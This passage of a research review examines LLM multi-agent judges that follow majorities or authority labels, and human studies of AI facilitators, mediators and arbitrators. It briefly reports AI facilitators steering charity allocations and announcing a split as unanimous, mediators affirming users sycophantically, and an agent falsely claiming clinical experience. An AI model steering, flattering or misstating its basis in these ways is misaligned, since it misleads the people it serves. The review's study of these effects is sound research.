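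The comparison still favours deliberation in one respect, because the agents had up to six rounds to improve a plan and the centralised agent had only one. A single agent allowed to check and revise its plan six times might have caught the same mistakes, although the models in Liang and colleagues' experiment were poor at correcting themselves. A central agent with full information could also send its draft decision back to the parties to check for errors.

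## When the central agent follows the majority or a claimed authority

A judge that hears every agent also learns how many of them hold each view and which ones have impressive titles. Huang and colleagues, in the same paper as the festival experiment, tested whether these cues can pull a group towards a wrong answer. In two of their tests, ten agents argue for five rounds and a central agent picks the final answer. This agent is a judge, though the paper calls it a "moderator" in one test and a "summary agent" in the other. The third test, on medical authority, uses a chain of agents instead.

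### Seven analysts against three engineers

In the first test, a new phone is getting bad reviews. The analyst agents have data from over 100,000 reviews, and 80% of the complaints concern heat or battery life. They want "Project Bedrock", an update that slows the processor. The engineer agents have found a bug in the graphics driver that makes the phone overheat during games. They want "Project Scalpel", a small patch for the bug. The researchers decided in advance that the fault is in the software, so Scalpel is the right choice.

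They varied which side had seven agents and which had three, as well as which project the moderator favoured at the start. They ran each combination four times and never instructed the moderator to follow the majority.

| Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Final choices in the four runs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Bedrock | Scalpel, Scalpel, Bedrock, Bedrock | 2 |
| Analysts | Scalpel | Bedrock, Bedrock, Bedrock, Bedrock | 4 |
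| Engineers | Bedrock | Bedrock, Scalpel, Scalpel, Scalpel | 1 |
| Engineers | Scalpel | Scalpel, Scalpel, Scalpel, Scalpel | 0 |

The moderator was wrong in six of eight runs when analysts were the majority and in one of eight when engineers were. If the majority had no effect, a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time. Each side had the same kind of evidence throughout, so the number of agents repeating it probably made the difference, even though seven analysts who have read the same reviews don't provide seven times as much evidence as one.

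Huang and colleagues treat any move towards the majority as a sign of conformity, including moves towards the engineers, who were right. When the moderator started out favouring Bedrock and heard seven engineers, it switched to the correct patch in three runs out of four. It could have switched because it was following the crowd or because it found the diagnostic logs convincing. The harm is much clearer in the second row, where the moderator started with the right answer and gave it up every time.

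The paper also reports that conformity was stronger when the moderator's initial preference matched the majority. The final choices show the opposite when analysts were in the majority. The moderator ended with Bedrock four times after starting against it, but only twice after starting in favour. This could easily be chance with so few runs, but three engineers did twice overcome both the majority and the moderator's own preference.

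The paper's claim relies on a different measure, the average share of judgments that supported each project. Bedrock's share was 66.6% when the moderator initially favoured it and 50% when it did not. These percentages are harder to interpret than the final choices because it is unclear what they count. Huang and colleagues describe them as the moderator's own outputs over four rounds, but their setup has five, and a value such as 71.4% can't come from four or five verdicts.

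The experiment includes no debates with five agents on each side. Such debates would show which project the moderator prefers when neither has a majority, and therefore how much a majority affects its choice.

The effect may also depend on the model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models in groups with seven peers, up to five of whom sided with the model against a wrong answer. Small models went along with the wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no allies, 25.2% with two and 3.5% with four, when the allies were the majority. Large models did so 7.1% of the time with no allies, and less with each ally added. Small models seem to follow the majority, while large ones seem to need only some support to hold their position. The models were ordinary group members, so a large model might behave differently as a judge.

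### A false story about a battery

In the news test, a company called Genesis Energy announces a "room-temperature superconducting battery". The story is popular and major outlets have covered it, but the scientists behind it have retracted their paper because others can't reliably reproduce key data. Seven "fast" agents rely on popular coverage and three "deep" agents check specialist sources. The summary agent then judges whether the story is true. It wrongly judged the story true in 6 of 10 runs.

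Huang and colleagues suggest that the summary agent followed a false majority. They write that the agents agreed in only one run that the story was false and converged on "true" in all the others, but their own records contradict this. Some judgments were unclear, so the percentages don't always add up to 100.

| Run | Judgments of "true" (%) | Judgments of "false" (%) | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
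| 1 | 44.4 | 55.6 | True |
| 2 | 60.0 | 40.0 | True |
| 3 | 40.0 | 50.0 | True |
| 4 | 66.7 | 33.3 | True |
| 5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | False |
| 6 | 60.0 | 20.0 | False |
| 7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | False |
| 8 | 40.0 | 60.0 | True |
| 9 | 0.0 | 80.0 | False |
| 10 | 20.0 | 70.0 | True |

"False" had more support than "true" in six runs. The summary agent sided with the smaller group in four of the six runs with a wrong verdict (1, 3, 8 and 10), so majority-following could explain only the errors in runs 2 and 4. Across the nine runs without a tie, the verdict matched the larger group four times.

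The planned majority for the false story also seems not to have lasted. If all seven fast agents had backed it, 70% of the judgments would have been "true", but the highest share was 66.7%. The deep agents may have persuaded some of the fast ones without persuading the judge. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages cover one round or several, so the percentages in the last round may have been different.

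Huang and colleagues also note that the fast agents kept stressing the authority of their sources and the story's high engagement. This explanation fits the records better. In one wrong verdict, the summary agent cited "ongoing public and media interest" in the battery to justify its belief. It may have been following the story's popularity with the public, even when most of the other agents disagreed.

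The wording may also have contributed, because it is easier to defend a technology's promise than to claim that it works. That verdict was about whether the battery is a "transformative energy solution", and the fast agents argued that breakthroughs often survive early setbacks.

This test had only one condition, so it can't separate these causes. Swapping the numbers of fast and deep agents would test the effect of the majority, and removing the engagement figures and outlet names would test the effect of popularity.

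### One experienced colleague in a chain of five

In the clinical test, five agents handle a patient's case one after another:

1. The first adds risk scores to the patient's record.
2. The second applies clinical guidelines and recommends Plan A, which is correct.
3. The third plays a senior clinician who distrusts "paper data" and recommends Plan B, which is wrong.
4. The fourth checks for allergies, other dangers and dosing errors.
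5. The fifth writes the final treatment plan.

In the printed excerpts, the patient has severe pneumonia. The guidelines recommend a combination of drugs, but the clinician wants the antibiotic ciprofloxacin alone.

The last two agents chose Plan A in all ten runs that didn't mention the clinician's standing. The researchers then told them that the clinician was highly experienced, but that authorities can be wrong. With this cue, both agents chose Plan B in all ten runs. In one excerpt without the cue, the final agent objects that 15% of local infections resist this type of drug. In an excerpt with the cue, it recommends ciprofloxacin, cites "my experience in similar contexts" and reports "very high" confidence. It had no such experience, and seems to have adopted the clinician's role as well as the plan.

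This is strong evidence that a description of one agent can change a decision when the medical facts stay the same, and that a brief warning may not prevent it. It is weaker evidence about a central judge, because the final agent in a chain acts after the fourth has backed a plan and may have deferred to the clinician, the fourth agent or both. A judge that compares the guideline and the clinician's advice side by side might detect the conflict more easily, or might defer just as much. Huang and colleagues could test this by giving both plans to one judge and moving the "highly experienced" label from one plan to the other.

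They also describe the clinical inputs as identical across conditions, and every run within a condition had the same outcome. The ten runs may therefore be close to one case repeated ten times. If so, they show how reliably the cue works on this patient, but not how often it would work on others.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that authority labels made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether it was right or wrong. Peer agreement also swayed models, and a wrong group misled models that had started out right more effectively than a right group corrected models that had started out wrong. A judge might therefore do better to write down its own answer before reading the others'.

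### Judging questions with no agreed answer

Unlike the three tests, most negotiations have no correct answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied how models judge about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. For most of the datasets that included human votes, the researchers kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

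They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in four roles:

- As an answerer, the model takes a side or says that the question is debatable.
- As a pairwise judge, it reads a short argument for each side and picks a winner or declares a tie.
- As a pointwise judge, it scores each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores count as a tie.
- As a debate judge, it reads three rounds of argument between two models, then picks a winner or declares a tie.

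The models were generally most neutral when answering questions. All five took sides more often as pairwise judges, and most did so as debate judges. As pointwise judges, they were less neutral on controversial and subjective questions but more neutral on ambiguous language. A model that tells a user "people disagree about this" may therefore still pick a winner when it acts as a judge.

The models often favoured saving more lives in moral dilemmas and tended to answer no to unsettled scientific questions. A party whose case runs against one of these tendencies would start at a disadvantage, and nobody could detect this disadvantage from a single verdict.

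A judge can take a side without being biased, though. The prompts asked the judges to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, and one argument can be better than another even if the question remains open. Radharapu and colleagues read transcripts and found that the judges' decisions depended more on reasoning and presentation than on which side an argument took. In a negotiation, this could favour the party with the more articulate agent, even if that party's need is no greater.

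The researchers also say that debate judges keep their initial stance whichever models are debating. Their evidence is that each judge's share of neutral verdicts barely changed with different debaters. But a judge could give neutral verdicts equally often and still choose different winners. Comparing the winners question by question would show whether this happened.

The models used are old, so newer ones may do better. In an early test, GPT-4o rarely gave a neutral answer unless the prompt offered one. A designer who wants a judge to be able to rule that a dispute has no clear winner should probably still include that option in the prompt.

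### Weighing evidence and confidence

Huang and colleagues propose several remedies after the news test but don't test any of them. They suggest weighting agents by the quality of their evidence and by how well their confidence matches their accuracy (calibration). They also suggest minority reports, updating each agent's reliability over time, limiting the combined weight of agents with related sources, and outside checks when a decision looks suspicious. Other researchers have tested some of these remedies.

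Weighting by evidence has the best support, because the auditor that Yang and colleagues built recovered more correct minority answers than an ordinary judge did. Even this system falls back on the answer with the most supporters when its other checks are inconclusive. The method also needs evidence to check, such as the retraction notice in the news test. A judge that opened the notice would have little reason to count how many agents supported each answer.

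Weighting by confidence has had some success as well. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had a central agent and six peers check 448 real claims. Each gave a verdict, y (0 for "true" and 1 for "false"), and a confidence, p, from 0 to 1. A formula then combined them:

s = (α·p₀·y₀ + (1 − α)·Σpᵢyᵢ) / (α·p₀ + (1 − α)·Σpᵢ)

Here 0 marks the central agent, i marks each peer, and α is how much the central agent relies on itself. The group's verdict is "false" if s is at least 0.5.

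Suppose the central agent says "false" with confidence 0.9. Four peers say "true" and two say "false", all with confidence 0.6. At α = 0.5, s is 1.05/2.25 = 0.47, so the majority wins. At α = 0.75, s is 0.975/1.575 = 0.62, so the central agent overrules the majority. The table shows the central agent's accuracy in per cent. In the condition with no weighting, the central agent read the peers' reports and decided.

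| Model | No weighting | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 67 | 73 | 76 | 80 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 69 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 66 | 74 | 76 | 80 | 78 |

All three models did best at α = 0.75, where the central agent counts as much as three equally confident peers, and worst when it had no vote of its own. The comparison changes both the confidence weights and the central agent's share of the vote, so it doesn't show how much confidence alone contributed. The paper reports only that the standard errors are below 0.09, or nine percentage points, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

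Stated confidence may also reflect an assertive style more than accuracy, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. In a negotiation, every party would have a reason to claim full confidence. Tillmann describes an earlier test in which votes weighted by calibrated confidence did slightly better than unweighted votes or votes weighted by raw confidence. Calibration requires a record of right and wrong answers, so it can't help with a conflict of interest.

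Limiting the weight given to similar agents addresses another problem, which is that a central agent may favour peers that run on its own model. When a GPT-3.5 central agent heard from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o peers, it agreed with 81% of the GPT-3.5 peers' verdicts but only 69% of the GPT-4o peers', although the GPT-4o peers were right more often. Han and colleagues see this as bias towards its own model. Some of the gap would appear even without bias, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. MiniRep, the reputation system for debates, includes such a limit as one part of a larger design.

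### Overruling the majority and recording dissent

A judge that distrusts majorities too much will also make mistakes. In the debates that *Minority Sentinel* (2026) analyses, 39.1% of questions ended in a two-to-one split, and the lone agent was right in only 25.5% of those. The researchers trained a small classifier on the debate records to decide when to overrule the majority. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points out of a possible 10. A language-model judge lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

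Minority reports have much less evidence behind them. Prakash's four-agent system produced them routinely, but its results don't show that they helped. The nearest positive result is in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that discussion improved accuracy more when agents were told not to hold back disagreement. Those agents were peers with no central agent, so the result is better evidence for encouraging dissent than for giving a judge a written minority report.

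In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than everyone else. The dissenting party should therefore write its own report, and the central agent should pass it on unedited. In the news test, the deep agents' objections already reached the summary agent, so a report would have helped only if someone else had read it or its format had led the judge to give it more weight.

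Huang and colleagues also suggest an outside check when the agents nearly all agree. In their own data, this check would probably have missed the errors, because opinion was split in all six runs with a wrong verdict. All the clear judgments agreed in only two runs, 7 and 9, and the summary agent got both right.

Checking every verdict that contradicts the larger group would have caught four of the six errors, with one false alarm in run 6. This rule is based on those same results, so it would need testing on new cases. It would also have missed six of the moderator's seven wrong choices in the phone debate, because they matched the majority's view.

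A simpler remedy could be to hide the cues by giving the judge one copy of each distinct argument, without the number of supporters or anyone's title. Huang and colleagues cite research in which hiding authority labels reduced people's undue deference, but they did not test this with their agents. Hiding the number of supporters makes sense in a dispute over facts. When the parties' interests conflict, however, the number who want an option can be a legitimate reason to choose it, so the parties should agree beforehand on how much that number will count.

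## How fair people find language-model mediators

When language models play the parties, nobody with a stake in the outcome can say whether it was fair. Three 2026 experiments used people instead, with money depending on the result. They tested a facilitator for small groups dividing a donation, a mediator that proposed changes to a finished deal, and a mediator in an angry buyer-seller dispute. Only the domain-sale study reports a direct rating of fairness, so the other two need more interpretation.

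### Dividing a donation in groups of three

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, ran two studies in which 879 participants helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. They worked in groups of three for three rounds. In each round, members saw three charities, privately divided a budget among them, discussed the budget by text for five minutes and then privately divided it again. The closer the members' final splits were to one another, the more weight the group had in the real donation.

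The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They converted it to a score of 75α + 25, with a floor of 0, and looked at how much the score rose during the discussion.

The first study (204 participants) compared three models that had only a short, general prompt. The second (675 participants) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout, and each group had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two kinds. The summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out common ground. The "principles" facilitator watched for six problems, such as one person staying quiet or the group agreeing without giving reasons. The prompts for both ruled out proposing a split. The second study's main results were:

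| Measure, per round | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Principles facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Group worked well together (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Messages from the facilitator | 0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
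| Inequality in messages sent (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Facilitation did not significantly change agreement. Parisi and colleagues describe its effects as consistently positive, but in these averages the principles groups gained 2.5 points less than unfacilitated groups. Agreement also had little room to improve, because at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect agreement. The task was much easier than the festival dispute, since everyone had the same information about the charities and nobody stood to lose money.

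Participants nevertheless preferred facilitation when they compared the rounds afterwards (p < 0.001). The strength of this preference is unclear. Only one of the three rounds had no facilitator, so someone choosing at random would pick it a third of the time. The researchers counted 239 comments in which people who preferred no facilitator said that the group already agreed. If each came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred no facilitator, which is about what chance would produce.

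People who said they cared how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32). That could matter in a negotiation, where the parties usually care a great deal.

### The illusion of inclusion

Many people who preferred a facilitator said it had included everyone. This theme came up 90 times among those who chose the summarising facilitator and 106 times among those who chose the principles one. But the first group mentioned their facilitator's recaps more often than inclusion (141 times), and the second group mentioned their facilitator's questions more often (134 times). Parisi and colleagues call inclusion the primary reason for preferring a facilitator, which is true only if the two groups' counts are added together.

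The researchers call the gap between these comments and what happened in the chat an "illusion of inclusion". Messages were no more evenly spread among participants with a facilitator than without one, even though the principles facilitator chose 251 times to invite quiet people to speak. Participants also sent about one fewer message per round, and the summarising facilitator wrote more words (186) than the three people combined (128).

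A facilitator can make a discussion look inclusive by thanking people by name, restating their points and asking what the others think, even if the same people do most of the talking. The risk for designers is that a group will report a fair hearing when the facilitator has changed only the tone.

"Illusion" may be too strong a word, though. Participation was already fairly equal, with members typically sending only about 1.5 messages more or fewer than their group's average. Message counts also don't measure whose views the others took seriously. If a facilitator restates a quiet member's one proposal and the group then discusses it, that member benefits without sending another message.

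The ratings after each round are a better test, and they did not show more inclusion either. People felt slightly less heard with a facilitator (4.4 against 4.5). So people reported more inclusion when they explained their preferences, but not when they rated a discussion they had just had. They may have remembered the facilitator's visible efforts to include everyone and given those as a reason.

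The first study shows a similar split between what people liked and how they rated the rounds. Participants liked Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku least as a facilitator. It sent only two messages per round, compared with five or six for the other models, and scored 3.1 out of 5 for making the discussion productive, compared with 4.1 and 4.2 for the others. But its groups had the highest average for feeling heard (4.3, compared with 4.1) and the largest rise in agreement (27.9 points, compared with 26.2 for Gemini and 17.3 for GPT-5 mini). These gaps are small relative to the spread in the data, but they don't suggest that the most popular facilitator was the most useful.

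### How facilitators moved money

The facilitators changed where the money went. Groups with the principles facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. An equal split gives each charity 33%, so the larger drop is about a sixth of an equal share. Parisi and colleagues call this effect "algorithmic steering".

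They think it happened because the facilitators kept repeating splits that members had proposed, so an unusual proposal could become the figure everyone reacted to. For example, in one transcript from the first study, a participant called Bear suggested 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for housing orphans. Another, Alligator, had chosen 50%, 50% and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. The Gemini facilitator then mentioned a zero for the orphans in five messages in a row, and within 90 seconds it announced that split as the unanimous decision, though it also asked twice whether the group wanted to give the orphans something. Its short prompt, unlike those in the second study, didn't forbid it from proposing a split, so it was acting as a mediator.

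The evidence for steering is less certain than the evidence on agreement. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities. It compared splits after the discussion, so some of the gap could come from groups that liked the women's charity less from the start. The explanation also doesn't account for why that charity lost money, since repeating unusual proposals could just as easily have helped it.

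If the explanation is right, steering and inclusion may overlap. The facilitator gave Alligator more influence by repeating Alligator's proposal. Whether that was fair depends on whether the facilitator would have repeated Bear's as often.

Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators had the most influence. Their survey has no questions about trust in the process or fairness, so they seem to have inferred this from the preference for facilitation.

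### Improving a deal that already exists

Yang and Nyarko asked about fairness in the domain-sale experiment. Its 344 participants negotiated in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the final deal was for them. Pairs in the control group kept whatever deal they reached. In the other group, after each pair reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes, then wrote a replacement deal that took effect only if both accepted it.

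People have more reason to be candid after they have agreed on a price. Suppose the buyer urgently needs the domain for a product launch. While they are still negotiating the price, the buyer will hide this, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed, revealing the deadline can't raise the price unless the buyer consents to a new deal. The seller can then also admit to wanting a quick sale, and the mediator can add an early closing date that suits both.

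The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the 319 people who reached a deal and completed the survey.

| Statement | Without mediator | With mediator | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 (0.38 to 1.11) |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 (0.32 to 1.10) |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 (0.28 to 1.01) |
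| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 (−0.23 to 0.31) |

The first four differences are statistically significant. The rise in fairness is 0.40 standard deviations, which is moderate. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had the mediator would give the higher fairness rating roughly 61% of the time.

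Both parties accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one party accepted, and in one pair both refused. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of *Inspire*, an earlier system for improving finished deals, in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. *Inspire* made the parties reopen their talks, whereas the language model drafted the new deal and the parties only had to accept or reject it. The two studies also measured different things. *Inspire* scored deals against the parties' stated preferences, while Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances and had no numerical payoffs to check whether the new deals were better.

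### The veto, the interview or the deal

People who had the mediator got a private interview, a new proposal and the right to refuse it. Because these came together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but it gives some evidence about them.

The proposal kept the original price in 73 of 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two, so a fairer price was not the reason for the higher ratings. Every proposal also included terms besides price, compared with only 16% of the deals these pairs had negotiated themselves. Most proposals covered when the buyer would pay, how the seller would transfer the domain and who would cover the fees.

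These additions may have improved the deals, because payment dates and transfer fees can cause trouble later. But participants did not find the new agreements clearer or easier to implement, though ratings on that question were already high. Some of the terms may also have addressed needs that few people had. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other subject, but only 28% of the people who took a position on it wanted it. The interviewer was instructed to suggest possible terms, so it may often have raised the idea itself.

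The interview could have raised the ratings even without a better deal. Satisfaction with the process rose almost as much as satisfaction with the agreement, possibly because people liked being asked what they wanted. The control group had no comparable conversation. Participants with the mediator had also read beforehand that the AI would look for "win-win improvements", which may have encouraged them to see the result as fair. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge both problems.

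The veto is the hardest part to assess because nobody had a revised deal imposed on them. People in the control group could also refuse an offer, so requiring consent was not new. The veto probably helped mainly by making the interview safe, since the worst result was keeping the original deal. In nine pairs, though, one person vetoed a change the other wanted, which could have left the person who wanted it less satisfied than if the mediator had never made the offer.

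A better experiment would add three groups: one interviewed but given no proposal, one given a proposal without an interview, and one required to accept the new terms. The mediator would act as an arbitrator for the third group, whose ratings would show how much of the fairness rating depends on being able to say no.

### An argument over a basketball shirt

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation after the parties had fallen out. A buyer had ordered a basketball shirt for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other, and they had to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

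The 164 sellers were people, and GPT-4o played every buyer. Sellers argued with no mediator, with another crowd worker as mediator, or with a language model as mediator. In the language-model condition, GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated from 1 to 10 whether to intervene. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. Both human and AI mediators could see how much each side valued each issue, which a real mediator would have to find out. The sellers learned only afterwards which of the other participants were AI.

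Talks broke down in 54.2% of disputes without a mediator, 58.0% with a human and 47.3% with the language model. None of the differences is statistically significant. With groups this small, the language model could plausibly have reduced the breakdown rate by up to 25 percentage points or raised it by up to 11.

The language model had a clearer effect on emotion. Another model scored the seller's messages for anger, fear and sadness, and the combined score fell from 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it. The score didn't fall significantly after a human mediator's message. Since anger often fades by itself, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark the points in unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. The score didn't fall significantly at those points either, which makes it more likely that the AI mediator's messages helped.

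The emotion scores are rough. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. They also cover only the messages around each intervention, so they don't show how the seller felt about the outcome.

### Trades that help both sides

Hale and Gratch also tested whether mediators helped the parties find trades. Each side had 100 points to divide among the issues, and the researchers estimated the room for a useful trade as

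IP = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' points

Integrative potential (IP) is 0 if both sides give the issues the same relative weight and rises as their priorities diverge. The simulated buyer always put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its own review online. IP is about 0.08 with a seller who has average preferences and cares most about avoiding a refund. It is about 0.59 with a seller who puts 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each other issue. If the second seller gave a full refund in exchange for the review's removal, the buyer would earn 57 points and the seller 70 on those two issues, a total of 127. With no refund and the review still online, the total would be 24.

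When IP was high, the language model led to more total points than the human mediators did, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The effect was significant for sellers' points (p = 0.04) but not for buyers' (p = 0.16). Disputes that ended without a deal counted as zero points, so the language model's lead could partly come from more settlements instead of better ones. The analysis also left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the language model helped people find better trades than they would have found alone.

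The language model may have helped by suggesting trades, which it did in 38% of the places where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The human mediators typically wrote that both sides would have to compromise, while the language model offered packages, such as returning the shirt for a full refund while both sides posted neutral updates to their reviews. But the human mediators were untrained, so the comparison doesn't show how a professional would have done.

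Hale and Gratch don't report any fairness ratings. A calmer seller may have felt better treated, or may have given up arguing. The simulated buyer also limits what the result shows about people. About half of the disputes in their study ended without a deal, compared with about one in five of the human disputes that the scenario came from.

### Praise and trust

A mediator can also win people's trust by agreeing with them, which may make a settlement harder. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), students prepared for a dispute between roommates by talking to a mediator for eight to ten minutes. GPT-4o was the mediator for 20 students and a professional human for 18. Average trust in the mediator, rated from 1 to 5, rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human.

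The AI affirmed what students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate of 18.9%. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI's praise made people less flexible.

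They then rewrote the prompt so that the AI would challenge vague answers and ask what might go wrong. They also made the model that checked its messages stricter. In a second study, with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but the change was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that people may trust a mediator less when it affirms them less. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small and took part in separate studies, and a rise of 0.41 is not clearly different from one of 0.67. The human mediators are a counterexample, since they gained about as much trust as the first AI while affirming people half as much. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the new version made students more flexible, and no negotiation followed in either study. The safest conclusion is that trust ratings alone are not enough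 to choose a mediator's prompt.

### When an AI makes a binding decision

People seem less comfortable with an AI that decides for them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments and found that people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human, a difference they call the "human-AI fairness gap". Giving the parties a hearing before the AI judge narrowed the gap, as did making the AI's decisions easier to interpret. The effect of a hearing is consistent with the idea that the private interviews in the domain sale helped raise people's ratings.

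*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for arbitration. Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, compared decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who read an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants again considered the algorithm less fair than the human. The combined procedure closed the gap, even when the human barely scrutinized the recommendation. It closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals.

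A smaller experiment with 264 people, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), found a similar pattern. Participants rated decisions attributed to an AI judge as significantly less fair, both in procedure and in the treatment of the people involved. They rated decisions attributed to a human and an AI together much like those attributed to a human alone.

If people barely notice how carefully the human checks the recommendation, a company could make a flawed automated process look fair by adding a token human reviewer. The researchers call this "human-washing". It resembles the illusion of inclusion, because in both cases people judge the process more by a visible feature than by what the process does.

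Arbitration services already combine AI with human arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" that helps draft awards, but a human arbitrator must review each draft, make any changes, sign it and issue it. Parties would probably find this fairer than an award by the AI alone, but their view is weak evidence of how often the human corrects mistakes. Better evidence would be the share of drafts that arbitrators change and how much they change them.

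In *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), however, most people chose an algorithm over a human to decide how to redistribute money between participants, though they rated the human's decisions more favourably. As in the charity studies, people's choice of process was a poor guide to how they rated the outcome.

The experiments don't quite show that people welcome AI mediators and distrust AI arbitrators because only mediators let them refuse, since the studies also differed in what people rated and what the AI was compared with. In the court studies, people judged decisions described to them. Each participant assessed only one kind of court, according to a Tinbergen Institute abstract (2025) on an earlier stage of the work by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. The buyers and sellers in the domain sale rated a deal they had made themselves. The court studies compared an AI with a human,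 while the domain-sale experiment compared an AI with no mediator. A human mediator might have raised fairness ratings by more than 0.71.

Knowing that the mediator is an AI may also affect how fair people find it. The sellers in the shirt dispute didn't know who was mediating, and Bergen and Kraus instructed the AI not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked. So neither study can show how people would react to a mediator openly presented as an AI.

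### Groups made up only of language models

We can't assume the human ratings hold for groups of language-model agents. In *Fair Like Us?*, models were stricter than people about which divisions they called fair. They almost always accepted envy-free divisions and almost never accepted divisions that met only weaker standards, while people's answers were more mixed. Training models on the available human judgments made them copy the most common answer instead of reproducing the range of opinion. Simulated buyers and sellers might therefore agree about whether a deal is fair when real people would disagree.

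Giving models a fairness questionnaire like the one in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* wouldn't show how fair people find a mediator, because the models have nothing at stake. In the AgentMediation study by Chen and colleagues, model judges agreed only weakly with legal experts about the parties' satisfaction, so they are not a reliable substitute either.

Effects on behaviour are more likely to carry over to groups of language models, and researchers can test them without asking how anyone feels. A central agent that repeats one party's proposal could steer a group of language models, as it may have steered the charity groups. To check, a designer could run the same negotiation with and without the central agent and compare the final plans as well as the agreement scores. Varying the order in which the agent summarises the proposals would show whether the first one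 gets an advantage.

The domain-sale procedure should also work with agents, but they would need different instructions. A person can see that a deadline is no longer worth hiding once the price is settled. An agent told to keep the deadline confidential might still hide it, leaving the mediator with little information to use. The designer could let each agent reveal specific facts to the mediator after the first deal and prevent the mediator from passing them on. The veto is easier to adapt, since a program can keep the old deal unless both agents accept the new one, but it protects the agents' owners only if the agents can tell a good revision from a bad one.

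When agents negotiate for people, those people can still judge the result. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that people seem to follow "unwritten" fairness rules when they trade, so an agent could accept terms that its owner would find insulting. Owners may also mind losing control even when they gain from it. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which people preferred an AI adviser that left the decisions to them, although they got better results when an AI negotiated in their place. Researchers could let agents negotiate and a mediator propose changes, then ask the owners to rate the deal and give them the final veto.
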